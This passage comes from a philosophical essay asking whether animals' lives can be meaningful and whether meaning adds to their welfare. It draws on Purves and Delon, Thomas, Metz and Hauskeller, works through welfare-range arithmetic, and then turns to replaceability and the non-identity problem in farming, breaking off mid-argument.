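Purves and Delon think this standard is too low. They discuss an example from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, in which researchers repeatedly puncture an ape to produce a polio serum. Frankl suggested that the ape's suffering had a meaning it couldn't grasp. Purves and Delon disagree, and compare the ape to an heir to a fortune who has spent his whole life in a persistent vegetative state. His lawyers give large sums to charity and save millions of lives. If he died, the money would pass to his miserly brother and the donations would stop. The heir's survival is extremely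 useful, but only in the way a shovel can be, because he has never done anything.

They therefore propose that an individual's life is meaningful in some way if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The individual contributes to something finally valuable, either by causing it or by helping to constitute it.
2. At least one of the individual's intentional actions causes or constitutes that valuable thing.

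Something is finally valuable if it is worth pursuing as an end. Purves and Delon don't give a full list, but suggest somebody's enjoyment of happiness they deserve as one example. An action *constitutes* something valuable when it is worth doing whatever its results, as composing a beautiful symphony might be even if no orchestra ever plays it. An individual acts intentionally when it pursues a goal because of what it perceives, wants or remembers. The evidence on agency suggests that many animals can do this.

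The sleeping heir and the ape both fail the second condition, because nothing they do produces the benefit. Making serum therefore adds no meaning to the ape's life, but its life could still be meaningful if it had raised an infant before the researchers caught it.

### Effort without reflection

These two conditions would still count some lucky accidents as meaningful. Purves and Delon imagine a man who gets up during a play to go to the toilet and steps into the path of the bullet meant for Abraham Lincoln. In Wolf's similar example, a woman smokes marijuana all day and the smoke happens to relieve the pain of a neighbour with AIDS. Both people act intentionally and do some good, but this hardly makes their lives meaningful.

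Purves and Delon think that an action must involve effort of the right kind to add meaning to a life. Requiring people to intend the good they do would exclude Alexander Fleming, who didn't intend to discover an antibiotic. He came back from a holiday to find mould in his laboratory dishes. But he meets the effort requirement, because he then spent several weeks growing the mould to confirm that it stopped bacteria. The requirement also explains why years of community organising can add more meaning to a life than writing one large cheque from inherited money, even if the cheque does more good.

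It is hard to say what the right kind of effort is. If the marijuana smoker worked for years at growing her own plants, she still wouldn't seem to deserve any credit for her neighbour's relief. Fleming's aim was at least close to the eventual benefit, since he was trying to find out what the mould did to bacteria. So the purpose of the effort may matter as well as the amount.

The conditions also allow the good to be the animal's own. If an animal's enjoyment is valuable for its own sake, a pig that digs hard for roots and enjoys eating them has a meaningful life. But then a Blob who worked hard at arranging his own pleasures might have one too, and Purves and Delon say his life would be meaningless. They could reply that the Blob's happiness isn't deserved, but then they would have to say whether a pig's is.

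Another possible objection is that animals never act in the full sense, because they can't step back and ask whether they have good reasons for what they do. Purves and Delon accept that few animals, if any, can do this, but they don't think meaning requires it. In one of their examples, Janice hears a cry for help at night and, without thinking, runs towards it and pulls a child out of a pond. If she had reflected, she would have done something less risky. The rescue still adds meaning to her life. She saw the child as someone to be saved, much as a mother may see an infant as something to be nursed. Purves and Delon call acting on such experiences perceptual agency, and believe that many animals are capable of it.

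But Janice can reflect, even though she didn't that night, and she may have run to help partly because of values she had thought about before. Her case shows that meaning doesn't require reflection at the time of acting, but not that a creature that could never reflect would get the same meaning from the same act. A better example might be a four-year-old who pulls a toddler out of the water. If the rescue adds meaning to the child's life, it is hard to deny that a similar rescue could add meaning to a dog's.

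### Parents and bomb-detection dogs

Purves and Delon's examples include a gorilla that picked up a boy who had fallen into her enclosure and handed him to the zookeepers, but also the care that animals ordinarily give their young. A hen, for example, leads her chicks to food and gathers them under her wings when a hawk appears. She acts intentionally and with effort, and the chicks benefit. If this is enough, a great many animals lead meaningful lives.

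A hen's care for her chicks makes her life meaningful only if it contributes to something valuable for its own sake. Some of the many young wild animals that die early may suffer more than they enjoy, despite their parents' care. Purves and Delon could say that caring for young is valuable in itself, just as a fight for justice may be valuable even if it fails. A vixen that kills a hare to feed her cubs helps the cubs but harms the hare. Purves and Delon allow for "anti-meaningful" lives, which contribute to bad things, so her hunting might add meaning to her life in one way and take it away in another.

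Purves and Delon think dogs that sniff out explosives have particularly meaningful lives, whether or not the dogs enjoy the work or understand its importance. They also think it doesn't matter that another dog could have found the same bomb, just as Charles Darwin's life was no less meaningful because Alfred Wallace would probably have had a similar influence if Darwin had never published. They also mention Traveller, the horse that carried General Robert E. Lee into battle. This is an odd choice because Lee fought for the Confederacy, which was defending slavery, so any difference Traveller made to the war may not have been valuable.

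The detection dog is a weaker example than the hen. It works hard, but probably for the ball or treat its handler gives it for finding the right smell. Only the handler's training connects what the dog wants with saving lives. The hen's effort is for the chicks themselves, although she can't think of their welfare as a valuable end. If meaningful effort has to be directed at the good it produces, parents may qualify more easily than working dogs.

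### Smoky, Laika and the shovel

Thomas agrees that animals can have meaningful lives but thinks Purves and Delon conflate two kinds of meaning, either of which can make a life meaningful without the other. One is purposefulness, the deliberate pursuit of a goal. The other is significance, which a life has if it contributes a great deal of value or is part of something very valuable.

Smoky, a dog found abandoned in a foxhole in New Guinea during the Second World War, accompanied an American corporal, William Wynne, on twelve combat missions. When soldiers were building an airfield, she pulled a telegraph wire through a 70-foot pipe, which saved them three days of digging that would have exposed hundreds of men to enemy bombs. Laika, a Moscow stray trained by the Soviet space programme, became the first animal to orbit the Earth. She died in space, but the data from her flight helped prepare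 for human space travel. Thomas thinks Smoky's life had both kinds of meaning, significance and purpose. Laika's was significant but perhaps not purposeful, since the scientists controlled most of it, so Purves and Delon would probably deny that it was meaningful.

To separate the two kinds of meaning, Thomas imagines someone who spends a lifetime fighting an injustice and fails. After this person dies, doctors discover that the person's blood contains the cure for a terrible disease. We could reasonably say that either the struggle or the blood made the life meaningful. Thomas then divides the story between two people, a failed campaigner and an idle television-watcher whose blood contains the cure, and argues that each life has one kind of meaning. Similarly, Thomas thinks the sleeping heir's life, which saved millions of people, is not as meaningless as the Blob's.

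Purves and Delon can reply that the difference between the heir and the Blob is one of usefulness. Thomas argues that people care about significance for its own sake. Many fear that their lives are meaningless because nothing they do will matter in a million years, and they would feel better if they learned that the effects would last. But they may want the lasting effects to come from what they did. They would be less comforted to learn that a coat they once threw away would, by chance, save a city in the distant future.

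If significance is enough for meaning, objects can have it too. Purves and Delon think it would be absurd for a theory to treat a life and a shovel alike. Thomas accepts the consequence, but thinks we should call the shovel's existence, or its presence in a particular place, meaningful rather than the shovel itself, just as we call King's life meaningful rather than King himself. Suppose a murderer breaks into a house and the family fights him off with a shovel, the only weapon within reach. Thomas thinks it isn't strange to call the shovel's presence meaningful. People also say that a star is too far away to have a "meaningful effect" on us.

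Thomas suggests that people resist this conclusion because they most want the kind of meaning they could be proud of, and a shovel can't be proud of anything. They may also assume that meaning has to benefit whatever has it. But an undesirable kind of meaning could still be meaning, just as there are undesirable ways of being famous.

This makes Thomas's theory consistent but its conclusion about animals less interesting. Saying that Laika's life was meaningful in the way a shovel's existence can be just means that she was important to space travel, which nobody denied. Thomas accepts part of this point, and says that the capacity for a meaningful existence can't raise animals' moral status if rocks have it too. Smoky's purposefulness is more interesting because objects like shovels can't have it.

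### Metz's reply

In *Recent Work on the Meaning of “Life’s Meaning”*, Metz (2019) proposes different words for what Smoky and Laika had in common. He would say that a dog that helps others has "made a difference" or has an "impactful" life, and would keep "meaningful" for the kind of value that human lives can have.

One of Metz's reasons is that animals share so little of what makes human lives meaningful. They can't get an education, compose poetry, discover fundamental truths or make up for a bad period in their lives by bringing some good out of it. Metz doesn't think this is a matter of species. He imagines "shumans", who are exactly like people except that they have pointed ears and can't have children with humans, and says their lives could be meaningful in the same way as ours. But most people never compose poetry either, and if raising children is enough to make a person's life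 meaningful, Metz needs to explain why raising young isn't enough for an elephant. He might say that human parents love their children as separate selves, which he thinks very few, if any, animals can do.

Metz's other reason is that people try to make their children's and students' lives more meaningful for the children's and students' own sake, but few would do the same for a dog. If they helped a dog to do something useful, it would be for the sake of the puppies or people who would benefit. This may be true, but perhaps only because most people have never considered that a dog's life could have meaning. A zookeeper might well want, for an elephant's own sake, to give it the chance to raise a calf. Metz could reply that the keeper wants the elephant to be happy and isn't thinking about meaning.

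Metz also raises a problem for both Thomas's theory and that of Purves and Delon. Suppose a dog does a lot of good for others, but only because somebody will whip it if it stops. The dog acts intentionally and the results are significant, so both theories seem to imply that its efforts add meaning to its life. Metz suggests adding a condition that the animal must act independently. That condition would need some care, because a conscript who saves his comrades under orders may have done something meaningful even though he never chose to be a soldier.

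Other philosophers whom Metz discusses think that meaning is mainly about making sense of a life, for instance by fitting its events into a story. Animals presumably can't do this for themselves, though a biographer could do it for Laika. Metz objects that rescuing a child from a burning house is meaningful even if the rescuer never fits it into a story. If so, an animal's inability to tell its own story doesn't show that its life lacks meaning.

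### Living as a dog

Hauskeller thinks that most lives are meaningful to begin with, and that we should explain how they stop being so instead of starting with heroes, whether human or canine. He regards meaning as something that individuals feel, and notice most when it is gone. An animal feels its absence when something prevents it from living as its nature equips it to live. Hauskeller's example is the panther in a poem by Rainer Maria Rilke, which has paced behind the bars of a Paris zoo for so long that there no longer seems to be any world beyond them. In the wild, the panther would have plenty of reasons to live.

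People may fail to see meaning in an animal's life because they can't see the point of what animals do. Hauskeller quotes the philosopher William James, who imagined his reader's fox terrier watching its owner read a novel. The dog can't understand why anyone would sit still like a statue when they could be throwing sticks. People understand just as little of what a dog gets from the smell of a lamp-post. So our failure to see meaning in a dog's life is poor evidence that it has none, although this comparison doesn't show that it has some.

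Hauskeller's account runs into difficulty when an animal is happy but can't follow its nature. He says that a happy life is always meaningful to the one who lives it, which would make the blissful chicken's life in the shed meaningful. But he also says that a life loses its point when an animal can't live according to its nature, which would make the same life meaningless. He seems to assume that an animal will mind being unable to live that way, but Browning's torpid tigers wouldn't. Hauskeller also treats "meaningless" and "not worth living" as blending into each other in practice. If they do, calling an animal's life meaningful may add little to saying that the animal fares well.

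The philosopher Mark Rowlands concludes that meaning in life is happiness that comes from an individual's nature and expresses it. His 2024 book *The Happiness of Dogs* grew out of walks with his dog Shadow, which he describes in the University of Miami's *What dogs teach us about the meaning of life*. Every morning Shadow chases iguanas across a canal, and by the next morning they are back. Rowlands noticed that this resembled Sisyphus's punishment, yet it seemed to be the most meaningful part of Shadow's day. Shadow is by nature a hunting and guarding dog, and the chase lets him hunt and guard. Rowlands thinks people find such meaning harder to achieve because they can reflect on their lives, which divides them between living and watching themselves live.

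On this view, the drugged chicken's bliss isn't meaningful, because it comes from the drug rather than from the chicken's nature. Taylor's Sisyphus is a less clear case, since the injection may have given him a new nature. The same question arises about Shadow, whose urge to hunt and guard comes partly from selective breeding. Wolf would probably ask what makes chasing iguanas worthwhile, and the iguanas gain nothing from it. Rowlands thinks the chase only needs to be worthwhile to Shadow.

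### Purposes that people assign

People often value animals for being useful, and Thomas's theory implies that usefulness can make their lives meaningful. Hauskeller argues that serving a purpose chosen by someone else makes a life less meaningful. He draws on the philosopher Kurt Baier, who observed in 1957 that a dog that just hangs around the house is no worse than a sheepdog, but that people find it degrading to be regarded as merely serving a purpose. Hauskeller infers that an individual needs purposes of its own, and that an assigned purpose leaves less room for them. William James suggested that a dog undergoing vivisection would accept its suffering if it could understand how much people would benefit, but Hauskeller doubts that this knowledge would comfort the dog much.

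A dog doesn't feel degraded by having a job, so Hauskeller's argument depends on how much room the job leaves for what the dog wants. Vivisection leaves none, but a sheepdog that is eager to herd may lose very little, because the dog and the farmer largely want the same thing. Cochrane (2019) argues in *Good work for animals* that work can sometimes promote an animal's well-being, partly through the pleasure it provides.

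The theories give different answers about whether being useful makes the life of a dairy cow or of Frankl's ape meaningful.

| What meaning requires | Dairy cow whose milk feeds people | Ape used to make serum |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting fulfilment, the use of reason, or a life story | No, because she lacks the abilities required | No, for the same reason |
| Intentional contribution with effort | Probably not, unless grazing is the right kind of effort | No, because it does nothing to produce the serum |
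| Significance | Yes, if the milk does enough good | Yes |
| Living according to one's nature | No, and less so if the farm leaves little room for her own purposes | No, and the experiment takes meaning away |
| Happiness that expresses one's nature | No, though she may find it in grazing or in company | No |

The cow is a harder case for Purves and Delon's theory than the ape. She grazes intentionally for hours every day, and her grazing helps to produce milk that nourishes children. If that doesn't give her life meaning, it must be because she doesn't graze in order to feed others. Caring for her calf would more clearly give her life meaning, but many dairy farmers separate cows from their calves soon after birth, so on this theory the farm may take away a better source of meaning than the one it provides.

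The dogs that could stop the shocks in Seligman and Maier's experiment also did more than Frankl's ape. They acted intentionally and with effort, and by doing so helped psychologists understand helplessness. Purves and Delon's conditions seem to imply that this added meaning to the dogs' lives, even though they acted only to escape pain. Metz's independence condition would avoid that result. Purves and Delon would like more research on wild whales and dolphins that approach people of their own accord. A dolphin that swims over to a diver acts freely and may contribute to science, but if the swim takes little effort, it won't add much meaning to the dolphin's life by their standard.

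## If an animal's life has meaning, is it better for the animal?

Laika's space flight made her life meaningful, on Thomas's theory, but it also killed her. Perhaps being significant did her a little good, which the harm far outweighed, or perhaps it did her no good. Even if animals can have meaningful lives, we would need a separate argument to show that meaning makes their lives better for them.

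### Why meaning might matter

Purves and Delon suggest three ways in which animals' capacity for meaning could affect how people ought to treat them. The most direct is that meaning may be part of welfare, in which case a meaningful life would be better for an animal than a meaningless one, other things being equal. A farm that left a pig nothing worthwhile to do would harm it both by making it suffer and by depriving it of meaning. The researchers who punctured Frankl's ape would have harmed it partly by taking away its chance to do something else with its life.

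But Purves and Delon defend only a claim about what would follow if meaning were part of welfare. They acknowledge that hedonism and desire theory leave no room for meaning as a good in itself, and that only some objective lists include it. They don't defend such a list, but they say that including meaning isn't absurd, because many people want meaningful lives and seem to have good reason to. This is some evidence about people, but pigs presumably don't want meaningful lives, so it doesn't extend easily to them.

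Some philosophers defend the view that meaning makes a person's life better for that person. Kauppinen, as Hauskeller explains, thinks human well-being consists of both happiness and meaning. Wolf also thinks a meaningful life is in a person's interest. But if meaning and the other goods on a list like Wolf's all require sophisticated thought, animals can't have good lives at all. Purves and Delon find this much harder to believe than the claim that animals can have meaningful lives.

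Second, Purves and Delon suggest that creatures capable of meaning have a higher moral status than creatures that can only feel. Factory farming would then be more seriously wrong, even if meaning didn't improve the animals' welfare. Thomas's point about rocks counts against this, and *Anything can be meaningful* also argues that objects can have meaningful existences. Purves and Delon could reply that only meaning achieved through intentional action raises a creature's status. They would still have to explain why a creature that can suffer but can't act intentionally should matter less.

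The third suggestion is that people who believe animals' lives are meaningless may care less about making animals suffer, so animals would benefit if people changed their minds. A hedonist could accept this, because the benefit would be less suffering. But the suggestion is a prediction about human psychology, and the change might not always help. Hauskeller points out that if being useful gives an animal's life meaning, as Frankl thought, people could claim to make animals' lives more meaningful by experimenting on them.

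### The idle man with valuable blood

Thomas doubts that meaning is good for everyone who has it. Suppose the idle man whose blood contains a cure cares only about his own pleasure, which he gets from television and beer. He has never wanted to be significant or have a purpose. On Thomas's theory, the cure makes his life very meaningful, but it doesn't seem to make him better off. If he said this meaning was worth nothing to him, Thomas thinks there would be no obvious way to convince him he was wrong.

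Thomas concludes that meaning probably benefits only those who want it or would appreciate it. Most people do, so it is usually good for them. Whether it is good for a pig depends on whether the pig wants it or would appreciate it. Thomas thinks that animals might want to act purposefully and affect their surroundings "to at least a minimal extent", and that factory farms might harm them by preventing this. But he doubts that the case against factory farming depends on this harm, because the physical suffering is a more pressing reason to stop.

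An objective-list theorist can reply that the example is badly chosen. The man did nothing to produce the cure, so Purves and Delon would say that his life has no meaning that could benefit him. A better example would be a man who spends ten years nursing his sick brother, and does it well, but says he sees no value in it. It is less obvious that those years add nothing to his life. Someone who thinks they add something will say that people can be wrong about what is good for them, as a lonely man can be when he says he has no use for friends. So the first man's indifference can't refute an objective list unless we already assume that what benefits a person depends on what he wants.

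This defends objective lists against Thomas's example, but it doesn't show that meaning belongs on one. Thomas accepts that his theory of meaning is compatible with a list that includes meaning. He only finds such a list less plausible than the view that meaning has to matter to whoever has it.

It is also unclear what it would take for an animal to want meaning. A hen has no idea of a meaningful life, but she does want her chicks near her and protects them from hawks. If that is enough, many animals want what makes their lives meaningful. But a desire theorist can already say that the hen is better off when her chicks are safe, because she wants them safe. Calling her care meaningful doesn't add a further benefit. We could ask whether she would appreciate meaning if she understood it, but a hen who understood it would be so unlike a real one that her opinion would tell us little, as with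 Browning's rational parrot.

### The sow with nothing to do

The philosopher Peter Singer, in *How are we to live?* (1997), argues that the need for purpose "lies deep in our nature" and that other social mammals share it. A sow with food and a warm, dry place to lie down still gnaws the bars of her pen or stands rocking her head, and Singer thinks she is trying to make up for a lack of purposive activity. He adds that a caged hen can eat her day's food in a few minutes and then has nothing to do. Some keepers scatter the food among straw or grind it finely, so that eating takes hours. The animals' welfare improves, even though they have to work longer for their food.

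Purves and Delon quote Singer's remark about the sow as a sign that meaning and welfare may be related. A simpler, hedonist explanation is that the sow is bored. *Pet Owner Perception of Ferret Boredom* quotes a definition of boredom as an "aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". If boredom is unpleasant, a hedonist can already count it as bad for the sow and explain why scattering her food helps.

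There is some evidence that animals get bored, and the best of it comes from mink and ferrets rather than sows. In Meagher and Mason's *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink* (2012), mink from bare cages were inquisitive and ate more treats than mink from enriched cages, though no more of their ordinary food. In a later experiment, mink spent less time touching the test objects after researchers moved them to better cages, and ferrets showed a similar change when they had time to play in a room full of things to explore. Hintze, Heigl and Winckler (2024) describe these results in *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs* and begin work on a test for pigs. They showed 39 pigs twelve things, such as silage and a mirror, to find out which ones pigs like, dislike or are unsure about, and reclassified five of the twelve based on the pigs' reactions.

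The mink findings also complicate Singer's interpretation of repetitive behaviour. The mink that paced most tended to show less interest in some of the objects. Perhaps pacing relieved their boredom, which would fit Singer's idea that animals use such movements to make up for something missing. But Meagher and Mason warn that the correlation was weak and that other researchers need to repeat the study.

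Hunger is another possible cause. Farmers usually feed pregnant sows about 60–70% of what they would choose to eat, to prevent obesity and joint problems. *Welfare of pigs on farm* reports that the sows are hungry for long periods, which makes them want to move around and forage. A sow in a stall can do neither, so she may gnaw the bars because she wants food rather than because she lacks a purpose. Hunger doesn't fully explain why sows explore, because those that have had enough to eat still do it to some extent.

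Hunger, boredom and frustration all feel bad, so a hedonist can explain most of what Singer describes. An animal with a goal can also still be bored. Burn, Ng and Parker (2025) note in *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* that animals come to dislike continuous, repetitive tasks. A rat that presses a lever for every mouthful has a purpose all day, but it may need variety more.

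To find out whether a lack of purpose is bad in itself, we need to consider an animal that lacks purpose but doesn't mind. Suppose one sow raises several litters of piglets and another dozes in deep straw for most of her life. Both are well fed, neither is ever bored, and their lives feel equally good. Someone who thinks the mother has the better life may still be picturing it as happier, or may be thinking of how much she does for the piglets. Neither thought would show that raising piglets is good for her apart from how it feels.

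### Human concerns

Singer mentions the sow while discussing American housewives of the 1950s, whom the writer Betty Friedan interviewed. One was a healthy 23-year-old with children, a new home and enough money, who felt she had nothing to look forward to. Singer thinks she and the sow have the same problem. He says doctors who gave such women tranquillisers solved it only by turning a dissatisfied housewife into "a contented zombie". So he thinks purpose matters for people even when they no longer suffer from lacking it.

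But this woman could compare her life with the one she had hoped for, and she wanted to do something with the years ahead. A sow presumably doesn't think about her life this way. She may feel restless without feeling that her life is pointless. If we pity the sow for having a pointless life, we may be attributing our own worry to her.

Philosophers may make a similar mistake if they assume that what makes meaning good for people also makes it good for animals. Thomas suggests that people most want meaning they could be proud of, but a hen can't look back with pride on the chicks she has raised or take comfort in having made a difference. If these are the main reasons meaning is good for people, much of that value is missing for hens.

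Hauskeller thinks it is a mistake to call animals' lives meaningless, and that such judgements express "humanist prejudices". He criticises Thomas for choosing Smoky and Laika as examples, because these examples suggest that an animal's life needs extraordinary achievements, preferably in the service of people, to be meaningful. If he is right, it would be a mistake to pity a pet for lacking such achievements.

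People can project meaning onto animals. Hauskeller quotes the novelist Leo Tolstoy, who watched birds gathering food and building nests and felt sure that goats, hares and wolves were happy and had meaningful lives. But a hare in late winter may be cold, hungry and full of parasites. Tolstoy wrote the passage while struggling to find meaning in his own life, and he may have seen in the animals what he felt he lacked.

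People who want to include meaning in animal welfare are less likely to project human values onto animals if they start with what animals themselves work for, such as keeping their young alive, rather than with what people admire. They then avoid judging animals as failures for not being heroic. It is still an open question whether a hen who protects her chicks gains anything from her efforts beyond how she feels and getting what she wants.

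### Counting the same good more than once

A hen leads her chicks across an orchard and scratches in the leaves to uncover insects for them. A perfectionist may count this as good for her because it is natural behaviour. Wilcox would count it as good because the hen chooses where to go, and Purves and Delon could count it because it gives her life meaning. If we add these up as three separate goods, we may be counting one good three times.

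The same problem arises when we add up the harms of confinement. Purves and Delon say that people make meaningful lives unattainable for many animals by restraining their agency, disrupting their social lives and preventing natural behaviour. If we have already counted each of these as a loss of welfare, we can't simply add a loss of meaning to the total.

One reply is that the three can occur separately. An orangutan that plays a computer game exercises agency without behaving naturally, and Smoky wasn't behaving naturally when she pulled a telegraph wire through a pipe. A hare that bolts from a fox behaves naturally but has little choice. So agency and natural behaviour are different, and someone can reasonably value both.

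Meaning is harder to separate from agency, because Purves and Delon's conditions for meaning already include agency. Suppose the hen's choosing is worth 1 unit to her and her contribution to the chicks' lives is worth another 1, so her morning is worth 2. If we count her agency as 1 and her meaning as 2, we get 3, because we have counted her agency twice.

Meaning, then, adds the hen's contribution to her chicks. But the insects she feeds them benefit the chicks, and we already count that benefit in the chicks' welfare. Having provided it may also be good for the hen, as many parents would say about themselves. Including that separate good would not be double counting, but a defender of meaning has to argue that it exists. Her pleasure in feeding the chicks doesn't prove it, since hedonists count that pleasure too.

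### How much would foraging have to be worth?

Even if animals' lives contain goods other than pleasure, these may not matter enough to change which life is best. On feelings alone, the drugged chicken in the shed leads the forager in the orchard by 252 units to 168 over their 42 days, or by 2 units a day. Suppose that agency, natural behaviour and meaning also give the forager 3 units a day of non-hedonic good, which is their value to it apart from how they feel, and that the drugged bird gets none. Over its life, the forager gets 126 units of this good.

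To combine the two kinds of good, we need a weight, *w*, which is the number of hedonic units that one non-hedonic unit is worth. The forager's welfare is then 168 + 126*w*, and the drugged bird's is still 252. The forager has the better life if 126*w* is more than 84, so *w* must be more than two thirds.

| Value of one non-hedonic unit (*w*) | Forager | Drugged chicken | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
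| 0 (hedonism) | 168 | 252 | Drugged chicken |
| 1/2 | 231 | 252 | Drugged chicken |
| 2/3 | 252 | 252 | Equal |
| 1 | 294 | 252 | Forager |

Double counting could change the result. Suppose the 3 units a day consist of 1 each for agency, natural behaviour and meaning, but these are really the same good. The forager then gets only 42 units over its life, and its life is better only if *w* is more than 2. At a weight of 1, the forager would have the better life only if the three were separate goods.

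The number of units is arbitrary, because we could always use smaller units and give each one less weight. The comparison depends on whether the forager's other goods are together worth more than 2 hedonic units a day, which is the difference between how the two birds feel. Nothing that philosophers or scientists agree on settles this. Experiments can help show how much a hen wants to forage and perhaps how much she enjoys it, but not how much foraging is worth to her beyond that. A hedonist will say these other goods have zero weight, and a perfectionist who thinks their weight is high can't prove it with a measurement.

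### Tortured Tim

One way to limit the weight given to goods other than feeling is to ask how much bad feeling they could make up for. The philosopher Bob Fischer uses this method in *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, which he wrote for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. The organisation had assumed hedonism when it estimated different animals' welfare ranges, the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have at one time. Fischer wanted to know how much the estimates would change under another theory of welfare.

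Fischer imagines Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical pain but still has friends, love, knowledge and practical skills. Fischer thinks it is very implausible that Tim is faring well overall. If Tim were, it would make sense for him to choose an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner, as long as the choice didn't affect the other goods in his life.

Suppose that feelings alone can take Tim from −10 to +10, a range of 20. If his other goods don't make up for the worst pain, they must be worth less than 10. Adding them to the greatest pleasure would take him to less than +20, so his range would be less than 30, which is less than 1.5 times the range hedonism implies.

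Fischer then grants that torture may have destroyed some of Tim's other goods, such as his autonomy. If it destroyed half of them, and all are equally valuable, the full set could be worth up to 20. Tim's welfare would then range from −10 to +30, twice as wide as the hedonist's range. There may also be non-hedonic bads, such as being violated. If these can be as bad as the goods are good, the range runs from −30 to +30, three times as wide as the hedonist's. Fischer thinks even this is probably too generous, but to be cautious he allows for a range ten times as wide. He concludes that feelings are a large part of welfare, even if they aren't all of it.

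This doesn't settle which chicken has the better life, because a welfare range describes how well or badly an individual could fare, not how well a particular life goes. Under the first version of the argument, other goods can be worth almost 10 at a time on the same scale from −10 to +10, and the forager needs only a little more than 2 from them to have the better life. So even if feelings make up most of welfare, other goods can decide which of two fairly pleasant lives is better.

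The argument also assumes that the greatest pleasure is as good as the worst pain is bad. Many people think extreme pain is worse than any pleasure is good. If the worst pain is −30 and the greatest pleasure is +10, Tim's case shows only that his other goods are worth less than 30, so they could still be worth more than the greatest pleasure. A judgement about torture may therefore be little help in comparing natural behaviour or meaning with contentment.

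Rethink Priorities also assumes that one theory of welfare applies to both people and animals. Suppose that chickens have a tenth of people's range of feelings. If an objective list triples the range for people but adds nothing for chickens, because they can't have most of the goods on it, a chicken's range falls from 10% of a person's to about 3%. A list that includes meaning could therefore make chickens' welfare count for less in comparisons with people's, which Purves and Delon might not welcome. The fall would be smaller if a hen's care for her chicks counted as meaningful, because her range would then grow too.

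## Does a good life justify bringing an animal into existence?

The bird foraging in the orchard and the drugged chicken in the shed both exist because a farmer expected to sell them as meat. If their lives contain more good than bad, farming may seem to have benefited them both. People have defended meat-eating this way for well over a century.

### The pig's interest in bacon

In the 1890s the English writer Leslie Stephen claimed that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand there would be no pigs. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie made a similar point about sheep and cattle. Critics call this argument "the logic of the larder" (Prindle Institute, 2022).

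The vegetarian campaigner Henry Salt mocked both men in a magazine article, *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896). He imagined Stephen looking at a carcass in a butcher's window and congratulating himself on having been its benefactor, since he had eaten part of its predecessor. The serious point is that buying bacon can't benefit the pig it came from, and at most pays for another pig. Salt added that the pig never agreed to be slaughtered in exchange for its life, and that farmers housed pigs in filth and butchered them cruelly. If that made their lives bad overall, Stephen's argument fails even by its own standard. But Salt also thought that nobody could show that being born was an advantage to any pig.

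The philosopher Jeff McMahan makes this last point more precisely in *Eating animals the nice way* (2008). He explains that "better" and "worse" compare two things. If existing were better for a pig than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for that pig, but there would have been no pig for it to be worse for. By the same reasoning, even a pig in constant agony is not worse off than if it had never existed. "Good" and "bad" don't require this comparison, so a pig's existence can still be good for it if its life contains more good than bad.

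Stephen may therefore be right that farming can be good for pigs. McMahan denies that this gives anyone a reason, for the pigs' sake, to farm them. A pig that doesn't exist has no interests, so creating it can't satisfy any. If farmers stopped breeding pigs, the pigs they would have bred would lose nothing.

But most people think we have a strong reason not to create an animal that would be miserable, although that animal has no interests yet either. If future misery can count against creating an animal, a defender of farming can fairly ask why future contentment can't count in favour. McMahan admits he knows of no satisfactory explanation for this asymmetry.

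The philosopher Christopher Belshaw agrees with McMahan that there is no reason to create farm animals for their own sakes. In Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*, he says that animals on humane farms have better lives than most pets or wild animals, but he is tempted to deny that the existence of animal life is good for animals. He supports humane farming because people like meat and enjoy seeing animals in the countryside.

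Belshaw anticipates the objection that even a good life includes some pain. If an animal's pleasures give us no reason to create it, but its pains give us a slight reason not to, we should close even the best farms. He replies that we would then have to get rid of most wild animals too. That shows the conclusion is awkward, but it doesn't show where the reasoning goes wrong. A better reply might be that the pleasures in a good life outweigh its pains, so the pains don't count against creating the animal, even if the pleasures don't count in favour.

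### Replacing one animal with another

Suppose a farm has room for one hen at a time. If a hen could live for eight years at +100 units of welfare a year, her lifetime total would be 800. The farmer instead kills each hen painlessly after two years and replaces her with an equally happy one. Over eight years, four hens have 200 units each, which also adds up to 800.

Whether anything has been lost depends on whose welfare we count. Godfrey-Smith (2022), in *Food and Farming*, summarises Peter Singer's distinction between two versions of utilitarianism. On the total view, we count the welfare of every animal an act affects, including any it brings into existence. The first hen loses 600 units by dying, but her successors gain 600, so there is no net loss. On the prior-existence view, we count only animals that are already alive, so her successors' gains do not offset her loss.

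Singer allows that animals may be replaceable in this way if they are conscious but have no idea of themselves as existing over time. He doesn't think this applies to animals with preferences about their own future. The distinction reflects a common view. Delon notes in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that people who accept painless killing usually say death matters less for animals because they are not self-conscious and don't make long-term plans.

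One objection is that killing a hen doesn't produce the next one, since the farmer also has to breed or buy her. *Against Animal Replaceability* argues that what follows from a sequence of actions isn't a consequence of any single action in it, so the new hen's happiness can't justify killing the old one. This objection works only if we judge the killing on its own. A farmer who plans the whole cycle in advance can ask whether the cycle does more good than the alternatives.

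Another objection concerns the moral rules people live by. The utilitarian philosophers R. M. Hare and Gary Varner thought that people should usually follow simple moral rules instead of calculating consequences. Delon argues in *Valuing Humane Lives in Two-Level Utilitarianism* that treating animals as replaceable weakens the parts of everyday morality that Hare and Varner wanted to keep. A farmer who sees hens as replaceable may find it hard to respect each one as an individual.

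Godfrey-Smith thinks replaceability distracts from a better argument. On the replaceability view, the second hen's life compensates for the first hen's death, though the first hen gets nothing from it. He would instead ask whether each hen's life, including her death, was good for her, since the farmer is responsible for all of it. He tests this by asking whether he would rather return after death as a particular farm animal or not return at all. He wouldn't return as an intensively farmed pig or chicken, but he would return as an animal on one of the better humane farms. He admits that the test is imprecise, and people who use it may be imagining how they would feel in the animal's place. He also thinks a life worth living is necessary for farming to be acceptable, but may not be enough.

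### Choosing between two breeds

Suppose a farmer is choosing between two breeds of chicken. Birds of the sturdy breed would average +5 a day. Birds of the heavy breed, whose legs often ache, would average +1. The farmer will keep 1,000 birds for the same number of days either way, and chooses the heavy breed because it is slightly more profitable. The non-identity problem then arises as follows:

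1. Each heavy bird's life is worth living.
2. If the farmer had chosen the sturdy breed, none of the heavy birds would have existed. Different birds would have hatched.
3. So the choice didn't make any heavy bird worse off than it would otherwise have been.
4. The sturdy birds never existed, so the choice didn't make them worse off either.
5. If a choice can wrong animals only by making some animal worse off, the farmer wronged no animal.

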